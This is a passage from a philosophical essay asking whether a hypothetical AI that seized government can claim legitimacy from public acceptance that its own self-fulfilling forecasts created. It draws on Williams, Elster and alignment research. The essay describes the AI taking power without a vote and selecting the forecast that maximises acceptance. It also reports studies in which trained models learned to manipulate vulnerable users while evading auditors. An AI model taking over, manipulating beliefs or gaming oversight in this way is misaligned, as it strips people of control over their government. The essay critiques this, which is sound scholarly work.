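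If people have thresholds, this is true. The nurse who accepts the AI once she expects 55 percent of others to do so had that threshold before anyone published a forecast. But the same threshold also disposes her to refuse when she expects fewer than 55 percent to accept. On the 10/60/90 curve, nine million adults accept the AI after a forecast of 90 percent and one million after a forecast of 10 percent, so eight million people accept in the first case and refuse in the second. If the 90 percent forecast would have shown that they were already willing to accept the AI, the 10 percent forecast would have shown that they were already willing to refuse it. The sugar lump is different because it dissolves in the tea whatever anyone predicts.

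The forecast of 10 percent would also have been true, and people who refused after hearing it would have known just as much about their fellow citizens as people who accepted after hearing 90 percent. So it wouldn't help the AI to reply that people count as informed only if they have heard the truth.

On this curve, with a baseline of 35 percent, consent would end up near 10 percent if people kept reacting to the latest figure, so the AI would also be wrong to claim that the country was heading for 90 percent anyway. This is why Heitzig's first rule leaves 90 out of its range.

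A better reply is that the forecast taught people something about the AI. Some may have reasoned that so many others would accept the AI only if the clinics had improved. If they were right about the clinics, the AI was a government they were disposed to accept, one that ran clinics well. But then a report on waiting times should have persuaded them just as well, and the AI could have published that instead.

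The defence succeeds when the forecast has little effect on people's willingness to accept the AI. Suppose that 70 percent would accept it after a forecast of zero and 80 percent after a forecast of 100, with acceptance rising evenly in between. The only correct forecast is about 78 percent. If 76 percent would accept the AI with no forecast, it can fairly say it found a willing majority. Even if it had forecast 10 percent, 71 percent would have accepted its rule.

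Having only one possible correct forecast doesn't show that consent was already there. In the earlier example where the AI improved the clinics, the baseline was 41.5 percent and the only fixed point was about 92 percent, so no forecast of refusal could have come true. But about half the country would accept the AI's rule only because of the forecast. If the AI had forecast 10 percent, just 19 percent would have accepted.

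A baseline close to the forecast also isn't enough to show a firm disposition. If the baseline on the original 10/60/90 curve had been 88 percent, a forecast of 90 percent would have closely matched the acceptance that was already there, but a forecast of 10 percent would still have eliminated most of it.

### Whether silence is neutral

A critic could object that a powerful ruler has no neutral baseline. Everyone knows that the AI can forecast its own acceptance, so if it publishes nothing, people may guess that the figure was embarrassing or that the AI intends to take power whatever they think. Either guess could change how many accept it. Heitzig's method likewise treats a refusal to answer as another answer with its own reaction, though he calls that reaction the "no-information baseline".

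Buck's definition of a reflexive forecast, as Harel explains it, relies on a contrast with "the usual standard conditions". This contrast works for wheat farmers, who don't normally read economists' forecasts of their own decisions. But if an AI has published a forecast every month for ten years, publishing is the usual condition, and a month without a forecast would unsettle people.

A better answer comes from medicine. The course of a ventilated patient's illness always depends on what doctors do. Even so, Mertens and colleagues call a poor prognosis false if the patient would have recovered with continued treatment. Continuing treatment is also an intervention, but it is the right comparison because it is the option the doctors rejected.

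The right comparison likewise depends on which decision the AI has to justify. To measure the effect of publishing the forecast, we should compare actual acceptance with what it would have been if the AI had taken office and published nothing, which is 35 percent in the running example. To measure the effect of the takeover, we should compare actual acceptance with the share of people who would have been willing to accept AI rule if the AI had kept running the tax office and left the government to Parliament. That share might be 20 percent, or 50.

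If every reasonable comparison gives a figure between 76 and 81 percent, it doesn't matter which is the real baseline. But if the figures run from 20 to 60 percent, the claim that most people would have accepted the AI unprompted is true on some comparisons and false on others. This doesn't help the AI's case, because line 3 requires a definite fact that the forecast could reveal, and if there is no baseline, there was no prior acceptance to reveal.

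### When every forecast is correct

In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves described a man who is about to leap across a chasm. Confidence helps him, and his chance of success always equals his confidence that he will make it. Any estimate he makes of his chance is therefore correct, whether it is 20 percent or 90 percent.

The same goes for the country in Oesterheld and colleagues' proof, where acceptance always matches the forecast, so that *f(p) = p*. Any forecast would be correct there, so a correct one would not be evidence of what people had thought before.

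Scoring the AI by its squared error on individuals wouldn't settle which forecast to make, because forecasts of 0 and 100 percent would both have zero error. Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, discuss the view that accuracy is the fundamental good at which belief aims, and note that Greaves and others have challenged it. The leaper shows part of the difficulty, since his belief would be perfectly accurate whether he was certain he would succeed or certain he would fail.

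Probably no country is exactly like the leaper, but some could come close. Suppose that the baseline is 35 percent and that 35 percent is also the only correct forecast. For each point that the AI adds to its forecast, acceptance rises by some fixed fraction of a point. If the AI then forecasts 80 percent, the results are:

| Rise in acceptance per point of forecast | Share who accept after a forecast of 80% | Error in the forecast |
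|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 44% | 36 points |
| 0.5 | 57.5% | 22.5 points |
| 0.95 | 77.75% | 2.25 points |
| 1 (the leaper) | 80% | 0 |

A survey with a three-point margin of error would appear to confirm the forecast in the third country, even though the baseline there is 35 percent, the same as in the first.

### Acceptance found, enlarged and created

*Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* distinguishes three ways a prediction can come to match its outcome. A retired teacher accepts the AI because it has always handled her taxes well. If it hadn't, the forecast would have led her to accept it, so the forecast is "self-securing" in her case. A shopkeeper accepts the AI because of the forecast, but he would have accepted it by the end of the year anyway, after a successful operation. In his case the forecast is "operative". The nurse accepts the AI because of the forecast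 and would otherwise have refused, so in her case the forecast is "transformative".

A survey would count all three as accepting the AI. The baseline would include only the teacher and the shopkeeper, and it wouldn't show that the shopkeeper's reason came from the forecast. So even someone who knew the exact baseline would not know how many people had reached their view independently.

A fourth possibility is that the forecast changes only the records and not anyone's view. Police who send more officers to a predicted crime "hotspot" may record more crime there, even if no more takes place. Likewise, officials who expect most people to accept the AI might count those who say nothing as accepting it. The survey in the AI's case is assumed to be honest, but a real government would need someone outside the government to run it.

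For the whole country, discovery and production are matters of degree. Suppose that 80 percent accept the AI after a forecast of 80, and that the forecast put nobody off:

| | Baseline | Would have accepted anyway | Added by the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance found | 78% | 7.8 million | 0.2 million |
| Acceptance enlarged | 55% | 5.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Acceptance created | 10% | 1 million | 7 million |

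With the 35 percent baseline of the running example, the forecast would have added 4.5 million of the eight million, more than half.

The clearest real examples of creation come from experiments with forecasts that contained no information. In 1968 Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson gave teachers the names of pupils who, according to a test, were about to make remarkable progress. They had really picked the names at random. Eight months later, those pupils' IQ scores had risen more than their classmates' had. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, found that people who saw badly mistaken algorithmic scores of themselves changed their behaviour to fit the scores. In neither experiment could the forecast have found anything, so the match must have come from people's reactions to it. (The effects were partial, and later research on teachers' expectations has mostly found small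 ones.)

In the middle row of the table, line 3 is partly right. The AI can truthfully say that most people would have accepted its rule without the forecast, but it can't say that 80 percent would have. The difference could decide whether it takes office. If the constitution required two-thirds of adults to accept a new form of government, about 1.2 million too few people would have accepted without the forecast.

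## Whether acceptance produced by a ruler can authorise it

Suppose the AI admits that 4.5 million of the eight million adults who accept its rule do so only because of its forecast. Line 3 of its argument then fails. But the AI could reply that eight million people accept its rule today, whatever the reason, and that their acceptance is enough to give it the right to govern them.

### Bernard Williams's principle

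The best-known objection to this reply comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*. His argument has five steps:

1. The first thing people need from politics is order, safety and the conditions for cooperating.
2. A state that terrorises its own people has become part of the problem.
3. A state that coerces someone, and also claims that she would be wrong to fight back, is claiming to be more than a stronger enemy. It therefore owes her a justification that she can accept. Williams calls this the basic legitimation demand.
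4. Might is not right. The state's ability to force her to obey doesn't show that it may.
5. So her acceptance of the justification doesn't count if the coercive power in question produced that acceptance.

The last step is Williams's "critical theory principle". He thought it was sound but admitted that it is hard to say when coercive power has "produced" someone's acceptance.

The AI's argument has a problem before its last step, because the AI surveyed people on whether its rule was tolerable, not on whether they accepted a justification for it. The only justification the AI offers is that most people accept its rule. Someone who asks why she should obey is therefore told that eight million others accept it, and more than half of them do so only because they heard a forecast of one another's acceptance.

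Williams's demand also covers the two million who don't accept the AI. Hall, in *Bernard Williams and the Basic Legitimation Demand*, explains that a state owes a justification to everyone whose allegiance it expects. The Spartans openly treated the Helots, a people they had subjugated, as enemies, so they were at war with them more than they were governing them. The AI can't say that it is at war with the two million rather than governing them if it taxes them and tells them that resistance is wrong. It doesn't have to persuade every one of them, but it owes them a justification, and the fact that most other people accept it is a weak one.

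### Whether a forecast is coercive

Publishing a forecast does not threaten anyone. If an ordinary pollster had published the same forecast and changed the same 4.5 million minds, nobody would have coerced anyone, and Williams's principle would not apply.

The case is less clear when the forecaster has power over the audience. American labour law deals with a similar problem. An employer may tell workers what he thinks will happen if they form a union, but he may not threaten them. In *NLRB v. Gissel Packing* (1969), the US Supreme Court allowed predictions that rest on objective facts and concern "demonstrably probable consequences beyond his control". If the employer could bring about the consequences himself, his prediction may be a threat. The AI's forecast that 80 percent of adults will be complying in a year is partly a forecast of what its own tax office will do to people who don't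 comply, and some people will take it as a warning.

Other people may feel no threat. The nurse, for example, accepts the AI because most other people do. If many of them comply only because they fear losing their hospital care, coercion has influenced her indirectly, but Williams's principle doesn't settle whether coercion produced her acceptance.

Williams worded the idea differently in an earlier book, *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). If you learn that you hold a moral belief only because someone else's power led you to hold it, and that this person benefits from your holding it, you have no reason to keep it. This version is broader in that the power need not be coercive, so an influential forecast would be enough, but narrower in that the power must be the only reason for the belief. It doesn't apply to the retired teacher, who accepts the AI because it has always handled her taxes well.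 It stopped applying to the shopkeeper when his successful operation gave him a reason of his own. It applies to the nurse if she came to think that the AI ought to rule only because of the forecast.

The book also describes how people might see this for themselves. Those in charge have taught them that their society is fair. They notice that they believe it only because they were taught it, that the teachers have authority only if the society is fair, and that the teachers would probably have taught the same thing if it weren't. The teaching then gives them no reason to believe it. The nurse could reason the same way. She changed her mind because of a forecast of 90 percent, but a forecast of 10 percent would also have come true, and the AI had an obvious motive to prefer 90.

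### Schools, loyalties and newspapers

Every state shapes the people it governs. The law requires children to go to school, where they learn obedience, among other things. If acceptance could not authorise a state that had helped to produce it, hardly any government would be authorised by acceptance.

Newey (2019) presses this objection in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loops*. Nobody rejects Boyle's law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas, because a school forced them to learn it. He also doubts that anyone could apply Williams's test. For a woman whose government indoctrinated her as a child, we would have to ask whether she would have accepted it otherwise. She would have in some of the other lives she might have led but not in others, and we have no way to tell which of those lives to consider. Newey suspects that people answer such questions according to whether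 they already like the government.

Williams's partial reply about schools was that lessons in mathematics or geography also show pupils how they could find things out without the teacher. Anyone with a sealed syringe and a pressure gauge can check Boyle's law, for example. A citizen can likewise check the waiting time at her clinic, but she can't check whether the AI ought to rule by looking at a survey whose results the AI's own forecast has changed.

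Newey's doubt about the test is also weaker when the influence is a forecast. It can still be hard to work out what a forecast did to someone, but we only have to imagine a different number in last year's newspapers, or no number, rather than her whole life going differently, as we would for schooling.

In *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, Aytac (2022) thinks that Williams's principle condemns too much. He imagines a ruler who discriminates against one group, the outsiders. The rest, the insiders, come to feel that they and the ruler belong together, and accept her rule out of loyalty. Her power produced their acceptance, but she used that power on the outsiders. Aytac compares the insiders to a woman who starts going out at night after the police arrest a violent man. The arrest influenced her, and may even have made her careless, but the police didn't coerce her.

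Aytac would therefore discount acceptance only if the ruler's power is its sole cause and the ruler exercises that power, directly or indirectly, over the people who accept. Censorship satisfies the second condition even for readers who never meet a censor, because the rulers know what they are hiding and the readers don't. The insiders are different because the ruler may share their bias.

By this standard, a lot depends on what the AI knew. If it thought 90 percent was the only correct forecast, it was as mistaken as everyone else. But if it knew that any of 10, 60 or 90 percent would come true if published, and published only the last, it withheld the fact people most needed to judge its forecast. It may also have predicted their reaction from tax and hospital records they had to supply. That looks like the indirect coercion Aytac has in mind, even if the newspapers were free to print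 what they liked.

### Power that supports itself

Cozzaglio and Greene (2019), in *Can power be self‐legitimating?*, defend the possibility that Williams wanted to exclude. As Rossi reports their argument, they follow Weber, who thought that successful rulers normally encourage belief in their own right to rule. On their account, rule is legitimate if it fits the values of the community and people can see that it does, even if the rulers helped to bring about this agreement. They consider three ways of defending Williams's principle and reject all of them:

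- Williams could say that it is wrong to use power to influence beliefs. But this is a moral premise, and he wanted a theory of legitimacy that didn't start from morality.
- He could say that rule which produces its own acceptance isn't really political. But this assumes what he has to prove.
- He could say that such a regime hasn't solved the problem of order and safety. But a regime that shapes its people's beliefs may keep order very well.

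Rossi thinks the last defence can work. A regime may look peaceful when it is at war with part of its population, and people can't tell the difference if the regime has shaped the beliefs they would use to judge it. He suggests that apartheid in South Africa may have looked like ordinary government to many people for this reason. He would therefore count people's beliefs about legitimacy only if they pass a test of how they were formed.

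Rossi's analogy is an academic journal. A paper's author may in principle be its best critic, but an editor who knowingly let him referee it would be reckless. The AI is in the author's position, since it predicted how people would judge it, influenced their judgement and then cited the result. Rossi's filter would discard acceptance produced this way. Discarding it would not show that the AI governs badly, just as a favourable report by the author doesn't show that his paper is bad, but the AI would need another argument for its authority.

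The filter would also count against many existing institutions. Rossi accepts this, and says that the more unequal the distribution of power, the less we should trust the stories that support it. Even if this makes the filter too broad, as a critic may argue, a milder version that discounted only the most extreme cases would probably still apply to an AI that runs every hospital and knows its citizens better than they know it.

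The AI might not satisfy Cozzaglio and Greene either. They think rulers are open to criticism when they use coercion in ways that conflict with the community's values. If people in this country think they should choose their own government, a takeover without a vote violates that value, even if they find the results tolerable. The AI would have the best chance of meeting this standard if its forecast changed what people value as well as what they will put up with.

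Newey draws a more sceptical conclusion. He calls it a "power loop" when an authority's attempt to justify its power to its subjects is itself an exercise of that power. The AI's forecast is a clear example. Newey thinks that power loops are a normal part of politics and that there is no neutral test of which justifications succeed, so justification can't be what separates politics from force. Protesters against the 2003 invasion of Iraq used the slogan "Not in my name" to deny that the policy was legitimate, but they were still engaged in politics and weren't at war with their governments.

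Newey may well be right that there is no general test. But the AI makes the much more specific claim that one survey gives it the authority to rule. We can ask whether the survey supports that claim without first finding the boundary between politics and force.

### Telling people how they were moved

There is a serious case for the opposite view, that the origin of people's acceptance doesn't matter as long as the acceptance is stable, informed and survives their learning where it came from. West Germany never held a referendum on its 1949 constitution, which state parliaments approved while the country was under occupation. When Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba surveyed West Germans in 1959, only 7 percent named their political institutions as a source of pride. By 1978 the figure was 31 percent, according to the political scientist David Conradt. The new state had helped to produce this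 pride through its schools and its economic success, but it would be odd to call people's approval worthless for that reason.

*Truth and Truthfulness* offers a test that suits this view. A belief fails if people would give it up once they properly understood how they came to hold it. Most of what we learned at school passes this test.

Suppose the AI has forecast 90 percent on the 10/60/90 curve, and nine million people accept its rule. An independent commission then tells everyone that only 3.5 million would have accepted without the forecast, and that forecasts of 10 and 60 percent would also have come true. What the nurse should do depends on why her threshold was 55 percent:

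- If she thought resistance was pointless, most people have still given in, so the commission's report gives her no reason to change.
- If she took other people's acceptance as a sign that the AI had treated them well, she now learns that most of them were following a forecast, as she was. Unless her own experience has been good, her reason is gone.

So the test counts the acceptance of the nurse who had merely given up, and who may never have found the AI's rule tolerable, but it can exclude the acceptance of the one who sincerely thought well of it. The test would also have supported the opposite result. If the AI had forecast 10 percent acceptance, the nurse who follows the majority would have refused, and the same report from the commission wouldn't have changed her mind then either.

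Testing the whole country at once creates another problem. The forecast led 5.5 million people to accept the AI. Suppose some of them withdraw their acceptance when they read the report, and everyone then reacts to monthly surveys as before. If a third of the 5.5 million withdraw, acceptance falls to about 72 percent, which is above the unstable fixed point at 60, so it climbs back towards 90. If 60 percent withdraw, it falls to 57 percent and continues down towards 10. Whether the AI passes depends on whether it loses more than three million people in the first month, and something as minor as the timing of a holiday might decide that.

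A defender of the AI could say that following other people is often sensible. British drivers keep to the left because other drivers do, and learning that the choice was arbitrary gives nobody a reason to switch sides. A country needs some government, and it may be reasonable to accept whichever one the others accept. This is a good reason not to start a civil war. But accepting the AI, unlike keeping to the left, gives one party power over everyone else, including the two million who refuse.

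Even a person who knows all the facts may misjudge them. *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy* (Brinkmann 2023) describes a talented working-class student of colour at an elite college whose tutors treat him more harshly than other students and whose classmates denigrate him. He drops out and comes to believe that he wasn't good enough. If someone showed him how differently the tutors had treated other students, he might still call their treatment of him tough love. Brinkmann concludes that injustice, and likewise legitimacy, can be impossible for ordinary people to recognise. If so, people's continued acceptance of the AI after disclosure is some evidence in its favour but doesn't settle whether its authority is legitimate.

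It also matters whether the AI itself makes the confession, because an AI that can forecast people's reaction to a number can also forecast their reaction to a confession, and could choose the wording that least reduces their acceptance. Rost also draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that someone dominates people if he has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere in their lives, even if he never uses it. By this standard, a perfectly benevolent superintelligent ruler would still dominate people who had no effective way to contest what it did.

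The opposing view is much more plausible if somebody independent explains how the acceptance came about and people can then remove the AI. West Germans had a free press and contested elections. If the AI's country had them too, and voters who knew about the forecast chose to keep the AI, it would be hard to dismiss their decision because of how they first came to tolerate the AI. The vote would give the AI authority only from then on, not for the year in which it had ruled on the strength of its forecast.

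### Approval that comes later

The AI took office before anyone had accepted its rule, on the basis that people would accept it later. Philosophers have discussed this kind of reasoning mainly in relation to paternalism, interfering with someone for her own good. Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), suggested that parents who restrict a child are betting that the child will eventually see the point, which he called "future-oriented consent". For adults he relied instead on the limits to their own freedom that fully rational people would agree to in advance. An AI that relied on future-oriented consent would be applying to ten million adults a justification that Dworkin used for children.

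The law sometimes lets later approval authorise an earlier act. If someone signs a contract in your name without permission, you can ratify it later, and the law then generally treats it as authorised from the start. But you normally have to know the important facts, and you have to be free to refuse. People who answered the AI's survey didn't know how the forecast had affected them, and refusing wouldn't have undone the takeover.

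Rosemary Carter, in *Justifying Paternalism* (1977), defended later consent as a justification for interfering with adults. But she denied that approval counts when the intervention itself created it, as brainwashing can. Otherwise, the more thoroughly someone changed his victim's mind, the better his justification would be. A forecast is far milder than brainwashing and leaves people able to reason. But Carter's worry still applies if the AI says it was right to take office because people now approve, when their approval results from what it did on taking office.

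Psychiatry has a practical version of the argument. In 1975 Alan Stone proposed a "thank you" theory of compulsory treatment, which holds that doctors may treat certain severely ill patients against their will if the patients will probably be grateful afterwards. William Gardner and colleagues tested part of this in 1999 by interviewing patients on admission to hospital and again after discharge. About half of those who had at first denied needing to be in hospital later said that they had needed it, but patients who had felt coerced didn't generally become grateful. People can approve of a result without approving of how someone forced it on them, so a survey only about whether the AI's rule is tolerable wouldn't show whether people approve of how it was imposed.

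In *Subsequent Consent and Blameworthiness* (2020), Jason Chen explores the idea that a patient's later approval may affect how far a doctor is to blame for treating them without permission, even if it can't make the treatment permissible. People in the AI's country might likewise forgive the takeover without having authorised it.

Later approval is even less helpful when a person would approve of whatever happened. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein discuss this in *As Judged by Themselves* (2019). Policymakers often say they want to make people better off by those people's own standards. If a policy changes those standards, people may endorse it afterwards even though they might equally have endorsed the opposite policy. The eight million people who accept the AI after a forecast of 90 percent and refuse it after a forecast of 10 percent are in this position, so the AI can't use their later approval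 to decide which forecast to publish.

In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009), Elizabeth Harman identifies a further gap in arguments of this kind. She considers parents who could cure their baby's deafness. They realise that if they don't, they will one day love a deaf child whose life and character deafness has shaped, and they will be glad they didn't choose the cure. They may be right about this, and their gladness may be entirely reasonable. But it comes from loving the particular person their child has become, and it doesn't show that refusing the cure was the right decision.

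Twenty years into the AI's rule, many citizens will have careers they wouldn't otherwise have had, and some will have children with people they met only because of it. They may sincerely be glad that the AI took over. If Parliament had survived, they would have had other careers and other children, and they would have been glad of those.

### Adapting to what is left

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe adaptive preferences, which people form when they come, without noticing, to want less of what they can't have. He asked whether the fox loses anything if someone keeps the grapes from him, since he no longer wants them. A government that looked only at whether preferences were satisfied would have to conclude that the fox loses nothing.

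Elster distinguished this from learning. Someone who moves to a city and discovers that she likes it has learned something that she will normally still know if she moves back to the country. Someone who prefers whichever place she is stuck in is adapting to her circumstances. As a safeguard, Elster proposed that if a person wants to do something and is free not to do it, necessity can't have shaped the wish.

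This helps to sort the people who accept the AI. The numbers below are invented, and they assume that everyone has one main reason:

| Main reason for accepting the AI | People | What would change their minds |
|---|---|---|
| They already wanted AI government before the takeover | 2 million | New arguments or bad government |
| The clinics have improved since | 1 million | Worse clinics |
| There seems to be no way back to Parliament | 0.5 million | A real chance to restore it |
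| The forecast | 4.5 million | A different forecast |

The first three groups make up the 3.5 million who would have accepted the AI without a forecast, so even this baseline includes people who had merely adapted. The experiments on rationalisation suggest that many people could have adapted in this way, since participants tended to view restrictions more favourably when they seemed certain.

Approval caused by better clinics is the easiest for the AI to defend, because the clinics are a reason to approve of it and people who mention them are responding to how it governs. The patients would probably still approve after learning everything about the forecast, but their approval isn't consent.

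The people who have adapted are harder to judge. Their acceptance might survive a disclosure test, because learning that you have resigned yourself to something doesn't make it less inevitable. A vote in which the return of Parliament was a real option would reveal their attitude. The people who followed the forecast might need a different test, such as a secret ballot held before anyone had published a new forecast.

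*In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (Donald Bruckner, 2009) argues that it can be rational to fit your wishes to what is possible, and that such preferences deserve respect if you endorse them on reflection. A man who can no longer play football and learns to love chess hasn't deceived himself. This seems right about football, but nobody stopped the man from playing in order to benefit from his new love of chess, whereas the AI removed the alternative to its own rule and then cited people's contentment as support for that rule.

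### Systems that change what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2024) models a version of this problem mathematically. Most methods for training an AI to serve people assume that what people want stays the same, but the paper drops this assumption. It represents what a person wants at time *t* as a reward function that scores whatever happens and has parameters *θ<sub>t</sub>*. The AI's actions can change *θ*, so it has to decide whether to use the person's standards from before the change or after it.

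A small example shows what is at stake. Suppose people score each year under Parliament at 6 and each year under the AI at 2. After a year of AI rule their attitudes change, and they score further years under the AI at 8. If Parliament stays, their attitudes stay the same. The AI could use any of these rules:

| Rule | Quantity the AI maximises | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Use people's initial standards throughout | *Σ R<sub>θ<sub>0</sub></sub>* | Leaves Parliament in place, 6 a year against 2 |
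| Use the standards people have at each moment | *Σ R<sub>θ<sub>t</sub></sub>* | Takes over if it looks at least four years ahead |
| Use the standards people end up with | *Σ R<sub>θ<sub>final</sub></sub>* | Takes over, 8 a year against 6 |

The four years in the middle row come from adding the yearly scores. Three years under Parliament total 18, and so do three years under the AI (2, 8 and 8). After a fourth year, the AI is ahead by 26 to 24. A more patient AI is therefore more willing to make people unhappy now to change what will make them happy later.

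The rule in the top row, which looks safest, would hold people to their old views for ever, even if they had changed their minds for good reasons. Of the eight rules Carroll and colleagues compare, one uses the standards people would have developed without the AI's influence, which requires knowing what those standards would have been. A more cautious rule allows only what a person would accept under every set of standards they might come to hold. That rule would prevent the takeover, but it might also prevent compulsory schooling, because many eight-year-olds oppose it. Carroll and colleagues found that each of the eight either allowed influence that seems undesirable or made the AI too cautious to be much use.

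Later experiments showed the same danger in trained language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models to earn approval from simulated users, and some of the models learned to get it through manipulation. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, a model could learn to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. An auditor who checked a few hundred random conversations might see very little wrong. A ruling AI trained on people's approval could similarly learn to manipulate those whose minds are easiest to change, and the national survey would show only that acceptance had risen.

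Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues propose in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that an AI follow standards suited to its social role, which the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on, instead of trying to satisfy whatever preferences people have. For an AI that governs, those standards might include a rule against citing acceptance that it had itself produced. People would have to agree on the standards before the AI had much influence over what they thought, but in the invented country it already runs the tax office, the hospitals and the power grid.
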